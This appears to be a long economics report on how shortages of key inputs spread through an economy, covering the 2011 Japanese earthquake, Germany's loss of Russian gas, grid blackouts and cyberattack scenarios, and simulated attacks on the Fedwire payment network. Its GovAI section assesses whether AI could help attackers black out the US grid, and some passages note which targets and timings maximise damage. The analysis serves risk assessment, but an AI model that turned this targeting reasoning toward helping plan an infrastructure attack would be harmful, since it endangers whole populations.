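The four prefectures hit hardest by Japan's 2011 earthquake produced 4.6% of national output, and their growth rate fell by 2.2 percentage points. That alone would lower national growth by about 0.1 points. Carvalho and colleagues fitted a production-network model to their data and estimated a loss of 0.47 points. When they removed the links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the model gave a loss of 0.21 points, so the links more than doubled the estimated loss.

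Actual growth in Japan fell by 0.43 points that year, but the match is weak support for the model because much else changed in 2011. Japan shut down all its nuclear plants, and they stayed largely offline for years. Schnell and Weinstein blame the slow recovery of industry on that loss of electricity. Carvalho and colleagues regard supply chains as an additional cause. Their comparison between firms cannot show how much the loss of electricity contributed, because it would not detect a power shortage that hurt every firm equally.

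Carvalho and colleagues estimate much higher elasticities than Boehm and colleagues do. They put the elasticity between inputs from different firms at 1.18, which makes those inputs mild substitutes, and the elasticity between all inputs and a firm's labor and capital at 0.60. Both estimates changed only modestly when they varied the assumed share of buildings and machines that the disaster destroyed.

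Part of the gap arises because Carvalho and colleagues used yearly sales, which cover twelve months in which firms could find new suppliers. Japanese firms could also turn to other domestic producers, while the American plants mostly needed particular parts from their own parent companies. The gap also reflects limits in the data, because Carvalho and colleagues knew who bought from whom but not how much, and filled in the amounts from industry tables. They also assumed the same elasticity for every pair of inputs. An average across screws, office cleaning and custom-built engine parts can exceed 1 even if a few of those inputs are indispensable.

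The result still shows that a shock can spread widely when the elasticity of substitution between inputs is slightly above 1. A firm that cannot get materials cannot fully replace them with its own workers and machines, as the elasticity of 0.60 indicates.

### What ordinary price changes reveal

Disasters are rare, so Atalay (2017), in *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?*, estimated elasticities of substitution from normal years, using annual input-output tables for 30 US industries from 1997 to 2013. When the elasticity is lower, an input's share of spending rises more as its price rises, so he could infer the elasticity from changes in the shares. Across four industries and their main suppliers, such as furniture makers and the lumber industry, a 1% rise in the input's relative price went with a 0.85% rise in its share of spending, which implies an elasticity of 0.15.

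A simple comparison of this kind can mislead, because a change in a buyer's own technology can alter both its purchases and the price. Atalay therefore used changes in US military spending, which raise the prices of some industries' products for reasons unrelated to other buyers' technology. The estimates were about −0.1. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but the margin of error includes zero and extends up to about 0.2, and Atalay settled on 0.1.

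His estimates of the elasticity of substitution between materials as a whole and a firm's labor and capital were much less certain. They were 0.84 and 0.88, with margins of error so wide that he could not rule out 1. Estimates from plant-level data range from 0.4 to 0.8.

With every elasticity set to 1, shocks to single industries explained 21% of the variation in US output growth. With his preferred, lower elasticities, they explained 83%. When inputs are complements, a fall in one industry's output reduces output in others, so economists need fewer economy-wide shocks to explain why industries rise and fall together.

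Atalay's data cover price changes of a few percent or tens of percent, but no outages, so the 0.1 elasticity estimated from them may not hold when nearly all of an input is lost. He also fitted one elasticity to all industries, although it differs a good deal between them. A single estimate of this kind tends to be lower than the typical industry's elasticity, so 0.1 may be too low for most inputs but about right for the ones that matter most.

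### Germany without Russian gas

In 2021 natural gas provided 27% of Germany's energy, and 55% of that gas came from Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans argued over whether their economy could survive without Russian gas. Economists publicly forecast the outcome before the gas stopped, and critics rejected their forecast, so this case does not rely on an elasticity inferred afterward.

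On March 7, 2022, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues published *What if?*, which forecast that ending Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5% to 3% in the short run, compared with the 4.5% fall during the pandemic in 2020. The forecast drew on a simple calculation for the whole economy and on the kind of multi-sector model that Baqaee and a co-author had used to derive the second-order correction to Hulten's theorem. Bachmann and colleagues called the cost "substantial but manageable" because Germany could buy energy elsewhere and adjust along the supply chain, for example by importing a gas-intensive product instead of making it.

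Industry leaders expected something far worse. On March 31 Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemical company BASF, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Chancellor Olaf Scholz warned that "entire branches of industry would have to shut down", and called it irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that do not work, according to Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023). In effect, both were claiming that gas users have a fixed recipe. BASF knew its own plants, and many of them probably did have one, but the dispute was over whether the economy as a whole did.

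The formula from the worked example on electricity shows how much depended on this. Suppose gas purchases equal 1% of GDP, a round figure chosen for illustration. The GDP loss is then:

| Gas lost | θ = 1 | θ = 0.2 | θ = 0.1 | θ near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 20% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 30% |
| 55% (all Russian gas, none replaced) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 25% | 55% |

Replacing some of the lost gas matters as much as the elasticity. At θ = 0.1, buying enough gas elsewhere to reduce the shortage from 55% to 30% cuts the GDP loss by a factor of eleven.

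Russia stopped supplying gas to Germany in the summer of 2022. In *The Power of Substitution*, Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), two of whom were on the original team, found that Germany replaced much of the Russian gas with imports from other countries and cut its gas use by about 20%. Industry cut its use by 26% and households by 17%. Output fell in energy-intensive industries, but industrial production as a whole declined only slightly, and the country had a mild recession. The paper concluded that market economies "have a tremendous ability to adapt".

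The outcome rules out an economy that needed gas in fixed proportion to its total output, since a 20% cut would then have reduced GDP by about 20%. But it doesn't show that gas was easy to replace. In the first row of the table, the losses at elasticities of 0.1 and 1 differ by only half a percentage point of GDP, which is too little to detect in a year that also had high inflation and rising interest rates. Even an elasticity of 0.05 would give a loss of just 2.7%.

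A mild winter, generous subsidies and the availability of imports may have made the adjustment easier. The weather reduced the need for heating, which could account for part of the 17% saving by households. It explains much less of the saving by industry, which uses most of its gas in production processes. In a cold winter, households would have competed with factories for gas, and the shortage would have been worse.

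Subsidies kept firms solvent and households spending, but they can make a gas shortage worse if they remove the reason to use less. Germany's price cap avoided most of this problem because it covered about 80% of a household's usual use and left the rest at the market price. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agrees that events matched the forecast but argues that good policy was key. The models assume that prices still give people a reason to use less, and governments often choose policies that remove that reason.

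The strongest objection is that replacing Russian deliveries with gas from other countries shows that Germany had other suppliers, not that its factories could manage with less gas. Bachmann and colleagues had included these imports in their forecast, so they were right about the total cost. But a country with no spare import capacity could not expect the same result. Germany also paid much more for its energy, a loss of income that GDP doesn't record because GDP measures production.

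### Time allowed and breadth of category

Estimated elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods because firms have more time to adjust. They can use up stocks while they look for another supplier, then test the new part, sign a contract and eventually redesign the product or the plant. In Atalay's data, elasticities between materials are somewhat higher when changes are measured over two years instead of one. Carvalho and colleagues cite Peter and Ruane (2020), who studied Indian factories over seven years and found elasticities of 4.7 to 8 between broad types of material. European Central Bank staff also distinguished between shorter and longer periods in their estimates for the 2026 Gulf energy disruption, but they assumed their elasticities and did not measure them from the disruption.

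Elasticities of substitution are generally lower between whole industries than between firms in the same industry. A carmaker can replace one mill's steel with another's, but not with plastic packaging. Baqaee and Farhi conclude that the extra damage from complements arises mainly in shocks to whole sectors, and that a bad shock to a single firm usually does less damage than its sales share implies. Specialized parts are an exception. The American plants could not easily replace theirs when their Japanese suppliers closed.

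The table lists the measured elasticities. The last column shows the GDP loss from an 80% cut in electricity in the earlier worked example, if the elasticity for electricity had that value:

| Inputs compared | Time allowed | Elasticity | Implied GDP loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All materials and the firm's labor and capital, Japanese-owned US plants | 6 months | 0.03 | 78% | Boehm and colleagues |
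| Japanese and other materials, Japanese-owned US plants | 6 months | 0.2 | 56% | Boehm and colleagues |
| Japanese and other materials, other US importers | 6 months | 0.42–0.62 | 10–19% | Boehm and colleagues |
| Materials from different industries, US | 1 year | about 0.1 | 71% | Atalay |
| All materials and labor and capital, US industries | 1 year | 0.84–0.88 | 7% | Atalay |
| All materials and labor and capital, Japanese firms | 1 year | 0.60 | 11% | Carvalho and colleagues |
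| Materials from different firms, Japan | 1 year | 1.18 | 6% | Carvalho and colleagues |
| Broad types of material, Indian factories | 7 years | 4.7–8 | 3–4% | Peter and Ruane |

No row measures electricity itself. The worked example also compares electricity with everything else, including labor, so the rows on materials alone are an imperfect guide to it. The rows that compare materials with labor and capital are closer in form, but they range from 0.03 to 0.88, and the lowest is the least certain.

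### Why an attack is more like the earthquake

German firms had months between Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the end of Russian gas deliveries. They could negotiate with new suppliers and switch some boilers to oil, while gas companies filled their storage sites before the winter. Rising prices also gave users a reason to save gas. An unannounced attack on a power grid or a payment network stops supply within minutes, which leaves no time for such preparation. A factory in a blackout also can't bring in replacement electricity the way Germany brought in gas from Norway and the United States.

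The American plants in 2011 were in nearly the same position. They had no warning, ran short almost at once, and could not bid for parts that nobody was making. Their elasticity of 0.2 is a six-month average, and some plants must have found partial solutions in that time, so the elasticity in the first few days was probably lower.

An attack may also do less physical damage than an earthquake. If it leaves machines intact, service may return before customers have used up their stocks of ordinary parts. The loss may then be smaller than the earthquake evidence implies for inputs that firms can store, unlike electricity.

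Attackers also choose their targets, whereas storms and earthquakes strike suppliers more or less at random, so the studies measure the loss of an average input. An attacker seeking the most damage would look for an input with no substitute and attack when demand is highest, such as during a cold week. An elasticity of 0.2 is therefore better treated as a high value than as a central one for an attack on a whole sector lasting several days. If the attack stops only one of many similar firms, and its customers have a few weeks to switch, an elasticity of 1 or more is plausible.

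## Electricity

Electricity comes closer than any other input to the extreme case in these models. It is cheap, and almost every producer needs it all the time. American customers buy about 4,100 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year at an average price of about $135 per MWh, for a total of about $550 billion, or 1.8% of GDP. One MWh lasts an average home roughly five weeks. The 1.8% share counts only what homes and businesses pay for power, and it is lower than the 4% that Baqaee and Farhi use or the 3.1% that Dew-Becker takes from the 2012 input-output table.

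The lower share reduces the estimated loss proportionally less when the elasticity is low. In the worked example, an 80% loss of supply now reduces GDP by 2.9% instead of 6.2% at an elasticity of 1, and by 47% instead of 56% at an elasticity of 0.2. If electricity is a bottleneck sector, meaning one whose loss holds back output far beyond its own sales, an error in the elasticity matters much more than an error in the sales share.

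### Why a small shortfall can black out a region

Power stations must produce almost exactly what customers use, second by second, because a grid has very little storage and most of its batteries run down within a few hours. By contrast, a mill can keep a month of grain in a silo. When power stations produce too little, operators have to disconnect some customers immediately. If they are too slow, the remaining power stations shut down to avoid damage, and the blackout spreads to areas that had enough power.

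The loss of supply can therefore be much larger than the damage that caused it. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack that damages 50 of the 676 large generators serving the northeastern United States, about 7%, and leaves 93 million people without power. Using 7% as the loss of supply in any of the earlier formulas would understate the size of the disruption.

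Customers can replace grid power only with equipment they already own. Hospitals, telephone exchanges and some factories have generators, but these usually cover only part of normal use and stop when the fuel runs out.

### What stops at once and what fails later

Electric trains, elevators, traffic signals and most machinery stop within seconds of a blackout. In the Lloyd's scenario, ports cannot load or unload container ships, and shops can take only cash, but most cash machines do not work. Mobile phone networks last several hours, until their batteries and generators run out. Water pressure drops because the pumps have no power, and sewage plants overflow. Sandia Lab News, published by a US national laboratory, adds that gas stations cannot pump fuel, which halts deliveries of food and other essentials.

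The Texas blackout of February 2021 gives some idea of how often power and water failures occur together. *Winter Storm Uri 2021* (Donald, 2021) cites a survey in which 69% of Texans lost power during the week of the storm and 49% had trouble with their water. Frozen pipes caused some of the water trouble, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of the power cuts.

Texas also had a feedback loop of the kind Elliott and Jackson describe. Cold weather froze gas wells, power cuts stopped equipment in the gas fields, and the resulting gas shortage shut down more power stations. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas report that the state's gas production fell by 45% between February 13 and 17.

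Adding up each sector's own lost sales misses these links. In the mildest version of the Lloyd's scenario, water supply and waste management lose $0.07 billion, about 0.1% of all direct losses, but failing sanitation forces many businesses to close.

### Pricing a blackout by the value of lost load

Engineers and regulators usually estimate the cost of an outage using the value of lost load, the amount users would pay to avoid losing one unit of electricity. Analysts can estimate this value by asking customers what an outage would cost them or by dividing a firm's output by the electricity it uses.

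The *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024), by the consulting firm Brattle, used a customer survey to estimate the value of electricity lost in outages. ERCOT runs most of the Texas grid. The study's estimate for a one-hour outage across the whole system was $35,685 per MWh, which is more than 260 times the average price of electricity and almost five times the roughly $7,500 of GDP that the United States produces for each MWh it uses. The state's regulator adopted the study in August 2024, according to Utility Dive.

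An hour's outage can cost more than an hour's output because it ruins work in progress and machines take time to restart. Households also value light and air conditioning, which GDP counts only at the price of the electricity. Small businesses push up the average cost per MWh. According to slides on the study by Brattle, they report moderate costs per outage but use very little power. A shop that uses 5 kilowatt-hours in an hour and loses $500 has a value of lost load of $100,000 per MWh.

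Much of the cost of a power cut arises when the power fails and does not grow with each further hour. Lloyd's cites research attributing 67% of the annual cost of US power cuts to interruptions of five minutes or less. The one-hour figure of $35,685 per undelivered MWh is therefore unsuitable for long blackouts. A week without power for 100 million Americans would mean about 23 million undelivered MWh. At that rate, the loss would be about $820 billion, although those people produce only about $175 billion of GDP in a week.

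### Economy-wide models: a cyberattack on New York in a heatwave

Economy-wide models start from a shortage of electricity and calculate how every sector responds. Avraam, Ceferino and Dvorkin (2022), in *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events*, connected a model of this kind to a simulation of New York State's grid. A hypothetical attacker with limited resources tries to cut off as much electricity as possible on a summer day, and the grid operator responds as well as it can. The results for one day were:

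| Scenario | Electricity not delivered | Loss of state GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Heatwave that raises demand by 9% | none | none |
| Cyberattack on a normal summer day | 408 MWh | negligible |
| Cyberattack during the heatwave | 2,401 MWh | $2 million |
| The same, with twice the attacker's resources | 21,800 MWh | $21 million |
| Cyberattack on a much more vulnerable grid | up to 25% of demand | $120 million |

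The heatwave alone does not cause a shortage, but it uses up spare capacity, so the same attack cuts off six times as much electricity as it would in normal weather. Doubling the attacker's resources then multiplies the electricity shortfall by nine and the economic loss by ten. The increase is so steep because spare capacity absorbs the first part of any attack. A small attack therefore causes almost no shortfall, while most of the extra capacity lost in a larger one reduces supply to customers.

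Almost all of the amplification therefore happens inside the grid. In this model, the economic loss is nearly proportional to the electricity shortage, at about $800 to $1,000 per missing MWh in each of the last three rows. New York's economy produces roughly $7,000 for each MWh it uses on a summer day, so the model implies that firms and households work around most of the shortage. Even losing a quarter of the state's electricity reduces a day's GDP by less than 3% in the model.

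The model's elasticities of substitution are too optimistic for a sudden blackout because they describe adjustments that take a year or more, while the simulated outage lasts one day. Avraam and colleagues recognize this and call their loss estimates a lower bound. Even under these optimistic assumptions, state and local government enterprises, which include public transit, lose 34% of their activity in the worst case.

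### Insurers' scenarios

Insurers want to know how large a loss they might have to cover, so they study extreme events. The Lloyd's scenario describes an attack that its developers considered improbable but possible, with a likelihood within the 1-in-200 benchmark that insurers must be able to withstand. The blackout covers 15 states and Washington, DC, which together produce 32% of US output. About half of the area has power again within three days. The report has three versions:

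| | Mildest | Middle | Most extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Weeks until 90% of supply returns | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Average days without power | 3.8 | 8.1 | 13.8 |
| Direct losses | $61 billion | $130 billion | $223 billion |
| GDP loss over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |
| Insurance claims | $21 billion | $40 billion | $71 billion |

Direct losses are $16.1 billion per day without power in every version. The region's normal output in 2015 was about $15.8 billion a day, so the direct estimate is roughly what the region would lose if its whole economy stopped and firms made up none of the output later. The comparison is approximate because the direct losses also include some household costs and count businesses' lost sales, which are larger than their contribution to GDP.

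The five-year losses are four to five times the direct ones and depend on further assumptions. While the power is out, exports from the affected area stop, and its consumption and labor productivity fall by half. In the mildest version, this lowers national consumption and labor productivity by an average of 0.61% over three months. A fall of that size in one quarter's GDP would cost about $27 billion, a ninth of that version's $243 billion five-year total. Much of the rest comes from later effects, including an assumed drop in business confidence of 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on the version. The economy takes more than two years to return to normal.

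There is little historical evidence for such a long slump. The largest real blackout in the same region, in August 2003, hit about 50 million people, and US GDP grew at an annual rate of about 7% that quarter. That blackout lasted a day or two for most customers, so it cannot rule out lasting damage from one that lasts two weeks or a month. But the trillion-dollar figure depends mostly on assumptions about how people behave after power returns, and little on how much firms need electricity.

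The Cambridge researchers also modeled an attack on the British grid and estimated even larger long-term losses. Silicon UK reported estimates of up to £85 billion at first and up to £442 billion over five years.

### What real blackouts have cost

The US Department of Energy estimated that the 2003 blackout cost $4 billion to $10 billion, according to Avraam and colleagues. That is $80 to $200 per person affected, at a time when US GDP was about $110 per person per day. The cost therefore equaled 0.7 to 1.8 days of normal output, and the outage lasted roughly that long.

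In Texas, operators ordered power cuts for 70.5 hours in February 2021, and the cuts averaged 14,000 megawatts. EUCI, which runs training courses for the power industry, reported that 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. Customers went without about 987,000 MWh. Three prices for the same event differ by a factor of up to 30:

| Method | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Dallas Fed's value of lost load | $4.3 billion |
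| Brattle's one-hour value of lost load, applied to every missing MWh | $35 billion |
| Early estimates of all damage from the storm and outages | $80–130 billion |

The $4.3 billion estimate, which Quartz took from the Dallas Fed's analysis, is about $4,400 per MWh of electricity cut. Texas produced roughly $4,700 of GDP per MWh that year, so the estimate is close to what one would get by assuming that output falls in proportion to electricity. It was calculated from the size of the power cuts, so it is not an independent test of that assumption.

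The $80 billion to $130 billion also includes burst pipes and other damage that the cold would have done anyway. The range is weakly sourced. About a week after the outages, the disaster modeler Chuck Watson estimated losses of up to $90 billion (Claims Journal, 2021, *Texas Deep Freeze Could Cost $90 Billion in Losses, Modeler Says*). In April the Dallas Fed quoted the $80 billion to $130 billion range and warned that it was very uncertain, and Donald was still quoting it in October. Estimates of insured losses, which are easier to check, were $10 billion to $20 billion.

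At least 210 people died. Counting each death as a loss of more than $10 million adds over $2 billion, about half of what the Dallas Fed estimated the lost electricity was worth.

Spain and Portugal lost power almost completely at 12:33 on Monday, April 28, 2025, and most customers had it back by early the next morning. The main Spanish employers' association estimated the cost to Spain at €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual GDP. Spain produces about €4.4 billion a day, so the estimated loss was over a third of one day's output. If about half of Monday's output was still to come when the power failed, Spain lost around 70% of that half. The business lobby made its estimate quickly, before anyone could tell how much work firms would catch up on later.

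Officials suspected sabotage at first, and a Spanish court opened an inquiry. Within a day, the grid operator had found no sign of an intrusion (World Economic Forum, 2025). A panel of 49 experts did not conclude until March 2026 that the blackout was an accident, according to the security news site Help Net Security. An attack would have caused much the same economic damage, since factories and shops lose power either way, but it might have delayed the recovery. In the Lloyd's scenario, utilities keep undamaged equipment switched off for days because they don't know what caused the failure.

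### Known attacks on power grids

Cyberattacks on grids have done far less damage than these accidents. In December 2015 an attack on Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Another attack a year later cut off part of Kyiv for about an hour. Ukraine produced about $6 of GDP per person per day in 2015. If each customer account served two or three people and all their output stopped for six hours, the first attack would have cost about $1 million in lost output.

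Operators restored service within hours after the 2015 cyberattack, and later Russian cyberattacks on the Ukrainian grid also caused only short, limited interruptions. Missiles and drones did much more harm. They destroyed equipment, and by late 2022 they had brought the grid close to collapse, with rolling blackouts now routine.

Two cases from 2026 suggest that attackers are becoming more willing to interfere with power supplies. Georgia Tech attributes a blackout in Caracas on January 3 to a cyber operation that accompanied the US raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Washington Free Beacon opinion article *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy* describes Iranian hackers shutting down a British power plant for several days. The plant was apparently small and the damage slight, as one would expect when other stations can replace the lost output. *US grid grows more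 vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the United States has not yet had a large-scale breach of its grid, but quotes a senior energy official who said the threat was "escalating and intensifying".

### GovAI's estimate for a $100 billion attack

In July 2026, the research organization GovAI published Matthew van der Merwe's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, which examines how large a blackout would have to be to cost $100 billion and what would stop an attacker from causing it. Van der Merwe estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week, about 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused.

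A week without power for 100 million people is 700 million person-days, and a ten-thousandth of that is 70,000. The 2015 attack on Ukraine caused at most 56,000 customer-days of outage, or perhaps 140,000 person-days, which is roughly similar in size to that 70,000.

The United States produces about $600 billion a week, so 100 million Americans, 29% of the population, normally produce about $175 billion. A loss of $100 billion is 57% of that. Under the sales rule, the loss would be only the value of the undelivered electricity, about $3 billion, while a complete stop in production would cost the whole $175 billion. The estimate therefore implies that the region keeps a little under half of its output through backup power, work that needs no electricity, and later catch-up. It also comes to about $4,300 per missing MWh, almost the same as the Dallas Fed's figure for Texas.

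The size of the blackout needed to cause $100 billion in damage depends heavily on what counts as damage. The mildest Lloyd's scenario implies about $690 of lost GDP per person per day without power, including losses over the five-year aftermath, compared with about $140 in GovAI's estimate. At the Lloyd's rate, a blackout affecting 100 million people would reach $100 billion in only a day and a half. Such a blackout would still be about 2,000 times larger than the biggest recorded attack.

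Van der Merwe examines two ways attackers might cause a week-long blackout and finds that the main constraint in both is organizational capacity, not a single narrow technical bottleneck. Attackers would need many different skills and would have to coordinate their use against dozens or hundreds of targets. This agrees with the New York model, in which the grid's spare capacity absorbs small attacks. It also helps explain why recorded attacks have caused much smaller blackouts than accidents have. An accident can spread through a grid by itself, but to keep a region dark for a week, attackers must overcome engineers' efforts to restore power.

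AI would help attackers most if it could do the work of a large organization, because the need for such an organization is their main constraint. Solving one technical problem would make little difference, since no single problem holds them back. Van der Merwe argues that an AI able to let less skilled groups carry out a $100 billion attack would probably create more serious dangers in other fields as well. This is plausible, but it concerns which danger to prioritize and doesn't make the grid attack less likely once such systems exist.

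The most capable states may already be able to organize an attack on this scale. Outside an active conflict, their main restraint is fear of retaliation or escalation, so van der Merwe considers it unclear how AI assistance would affect the risk from states. The Caracas blackout fits this view because it happened during a military operation.

Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around it, and that attacks causing $10 billion in damage may be a more useful threshold. At the same cost per person, $10 billion corresponds to 10 million people without power for a week, or 35 million for two days. The 2003 blackout, an accident, may have cost that much, which supports the view that damage of this size is qualitatively easier to cause than $100 billion in damage. An attack of this size would still be a thousand times larger than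 any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

Loss estimates for smaller scenarios are just as sensitive to the value assigned to each lost MWh. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes an attack that cuts off about 1 million customers and 3 to 5 gigawatts of demand, with the aim of causing billions of dollars in direct losses. A one-day outage of that size would leave 72,000 to 120,000 MWh of demand unserved. The loss would be $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion at the Dallas Fed's value and $2.6 billion to $4.3 billion at Brattle's one-hour value. At the lower value, the outage would have to last about a week for losses to reach billions of dollars.

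The security company Centrii estimates that an attack on the Texas grid could affect 30 million people and cost $12 billion to $65 billion, according to Batteries International. Texas now produces about $7.7 billion a day, so the upper figure equals more than eight days of the state's entire output. Centrii sells protection against such attacks, so its estimate deserves more caution than those from independent researchers.

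### Whether the evidence supports high or low losses

Dividing each estimate by the electricity not delivered puts them all on the same scale. The Lloyd's figures are in 2015 dollars and come from the most extreme version of its scenario.

| Source of the estimate | Cost per missing MWh |
|---|---|
| Average price that customers pay, which is also the sales rule | $135 |
| Avraam and colleagues, New York attack | $800–1,000 |
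| GovAI, 100 million people for a week | $4,300 |
| Dallas Fed, Texas 2021 | $4,400 |
| Lloyd's, direct losses | $6,200 |
| US GDP per MWh, or a loss in full proportion to the shortage | $7,500 |
| Lloyd's, including the five-year aftermath | $28,000 |
| Brattle, one-hour outage | $35,685 |

The 2003 and 2025 blackouts fit the high-loss version of the theory, in which electricity has an elasticity of substitution near zero. During the affected hours, Spain lost about 70% of its normal output, and the affected parts of North America lost at least a large share of theirs. The sales rule predicts a loss of around 2% in both cases. Even if catch-up recovered half of the lost output, the rule would understate the loss by a factor of more than ten.

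Firms avoided roughly half of the largest plausible loss in both the Northridge earthquake and the San Francisco earthquake scenario. Van der Merwe's estimate implies 43%. A reasonable central assumption is therefore that a region loses about half of its normal output during a blackout of a few days, with a range from about a third to nearly all of it, before counting deaths and damage to equipment.

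The low-loss version is still the better guide when the grid's spare capacity can cover the shortage, because no customers lose power. It is also the better guide when a mild shortage comes with enough warning for operators to pay large users to cut back, because the least valuable uses then stop first. Attackers would presumably try to avoid both situations.

Losses from blackouts that last weeks are much harder to estimate. Generators would run out of fuel and some businesses would close, raising the daily loss, but people would also move to places with power and resume work there, lowering it. None of the measured blackouts lasted long enough to show which effect is stronger.

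## Payments

When payments fail, shops still have goods, factories still have power, and customers still have money in their accounts. Trade can continue as long as sellers are willing to wait for payment. A payments outage therefore tends to reduce output only a little at first, and more as cash, savings and trust run out, whereas a blackout stops most work within seconds.

### From a card tap to final settlement

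Most payments happen in two stages. When a customer taps a card, the shop's terminal sends a request to the shop's payment processor, which passes it through a card network such as Visa to the bank that issued the card. That bank checks the account and approves the purchase within seconds, but the shop has only a promise of payment. Later, the network works out what each bank owes the others (clearing), and the banks pay one another the net amounts (settlement). The shop usually gets its money a day or two after the sale.

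A clearing house processes wages and regular bills in batches and nets them in the same way. Large or urgent transfers in the United States go through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs. Each bank has an account at the Federal Reserve, and the money in it is called reserves. When a bank sends an instruction, Fedwire moves reserves to the recipient's bank at once, and the sender cannot take the payment back.

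At several points in this chain, many payments depend on one company. One processor may serve thousands of shops, and one technology firm may run the systems of dozens of banks. Many payments also depend on a few large banks. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, found that the five most active banks send close to half of the money sent over Fedwire.

### Why fees say little about what depends on payments

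If a shop pays a 2% card fee on $100 of groceries, the sales rule values the card service at $2. If the card system fails and the customer has no other way to pay, the shop loses a $100 sale, 50 times the fee. If the customer pays in cash or comes back the next day, the shop loses almost nothing. The fee is $2 in both cases, so the loss can't be predicted from the fee alone.

Fedwire is a more extreme case. In 2020 it processed about 700,000 transfers a day, worth over $3 trillion. Even at $1 per transfer, its annual fees would be less than 0.001% of GDP.

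The value of the payments is an equally poor guide to the loss, because it is far too large. In 2018 Fedwire moved an average of $2.8 trillion a day, about 35 times the GDP of a working day. Much of that was banks lending to one another and settling trades in securities. A day's delay does not destroy the money being moved, so the loss depends on how much production and spending stops while people wait.

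### A simulated attack on one of the busiest banks

Eisenbach and colleagues, then economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, simulated a cyberattack that stops one of the five most active banks from sending payments for a day. They used confidential records of 2018 Fedwire payments and each bank's end-of-day reserves. Fedwire credits incoming payments to the attacked bank's account whether or not the bank's own computers work, so money builds up there.

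The researchers then recalculated every other bank's reserves without the missing payments. They counted a bank as impaired if its reserves ended the day more than two standard deviations below its average for the previous 30 days. On average, the attack impaired 6% of the other banks. Because these were mostly large banks, they held 38% of bank assets. In the later journal version, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022), *Cyber risk and the US financial system*, the impaired share of the network is 31%.

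These percentages measure shortages of ready money, which an impaired bank could often cover by borrowing. The simulation also assumes that the attacked bank cannot send any payments by other means for the whole day.

An attack on a day when payments are known to be heavy, such as a major settlement date, does about 11% more damage than one on an average day. An attacker who somehow knew the worst possible day for a particular bank could do 63% more.

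In a second simulation, banks respond to the missing money by hoarding their own. Each bank stops paying for the rest of the day once its outgoing payments exceed its incoming ones by more than they did at any moment in 2018. This protects that bank but deprives others of funds, some of which then start hoarding too. The share of the network impaired grows by only about 1%, but many more payments go unmade. The total value of unmade payments, including the attacked bank's, can exceed 2.5 times daily GDP, with the hoarding banks accounting for about 0.75 times daily GDP.

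Eisenbach and colleagues infer that an attack could have a sizable effect on economic activity. That is hard to establish from these figures for a one-day outage, because most of the unsent payments are transfers between financial firms, and banks could send many of them the next morning.

Attackers could also reach the big banks indirectly. Disabling a technology provider with several large and medium-sized clients would impair banks holding an average of 60% of assets. On 23 of the 250 days in the 2018 data, attackers could have impaired one of the top five banks by stopping a well-chosen group of small banks, with an average of 24 banks in the group. This was possible on 180 days if the targets also included the US branches of foreign banks.

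A longer outage is much more dangerous. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), in *When It Rains, It Pours*, repeated the exercise with 2020 data. The reserves that impaired banks would need to return to their thresholds grew from $120 billion on the first day of an outage to $1.1 trillion on the fifth. During the market panic of March 2020, the shortfall reached almost $1.5 trillion by the fifth day. The danger then fell as the Federal Reserve added money to the banking system, because banks with larger reserves can better withstand a missing payment.

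In the closest recent event, which was far milder, a software bug slowed payments at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, on November 16, 2026. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*, report that other banks' services kept working and that their customers had trouble mainly when they dealt with Chase. Processing was back to normal that evening, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Says Software Fault No Longer Delays Transactions* (2026). Chase slowed down but did not stop, so the event provides little evidence about the effects of a complete failure.

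### A real attack on a technology provider

Kotidis and Schreft (2023), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, studied an actual attack, lasting several days, on a technology company that gave more than 50 banks their usual connection to Fedwire. The company took its systems offline when it discovered the intruders. Kotidis and Schreft used confidential Federal Reserve data and do not disclose the company's name or the dates.

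They compared the company's customers with other banks that were sending payments to the same recipients. The attack reduced the value of the customers' payments by 46% on the first day, about 20% over the middle days and 18% on the last. Since these customers normally sent 0.7% of the value on Fedwire, the attack disrupted 0.32% of all Fedwire payments by value on the first day. A simple comparison with the same day a week earlier shows a larger fall of 72%, which would put the disruption at 0.5%.

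The affected banks still sent some payments by slower methods. They could type instructions into a website or telephone the Federal Reserve, which usually accepts three payments per call. Staff needed advance authorization and had to prove their identity, and many banks started late. Normally 93% of these banks send at least one payment a day, but only 74% did so on the first day of the attack. Without the backup methods, they could not have sent any payments.

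The Federal Reserve also kept Fedwire open into the evening. This raised the value of the customers' first-day payments by about 6 percentage points but not their number, because banks used the extra time for their largest transfers. The benefit is hard to measure exactly, since some banks may have delayed payments once they knew they had more time.

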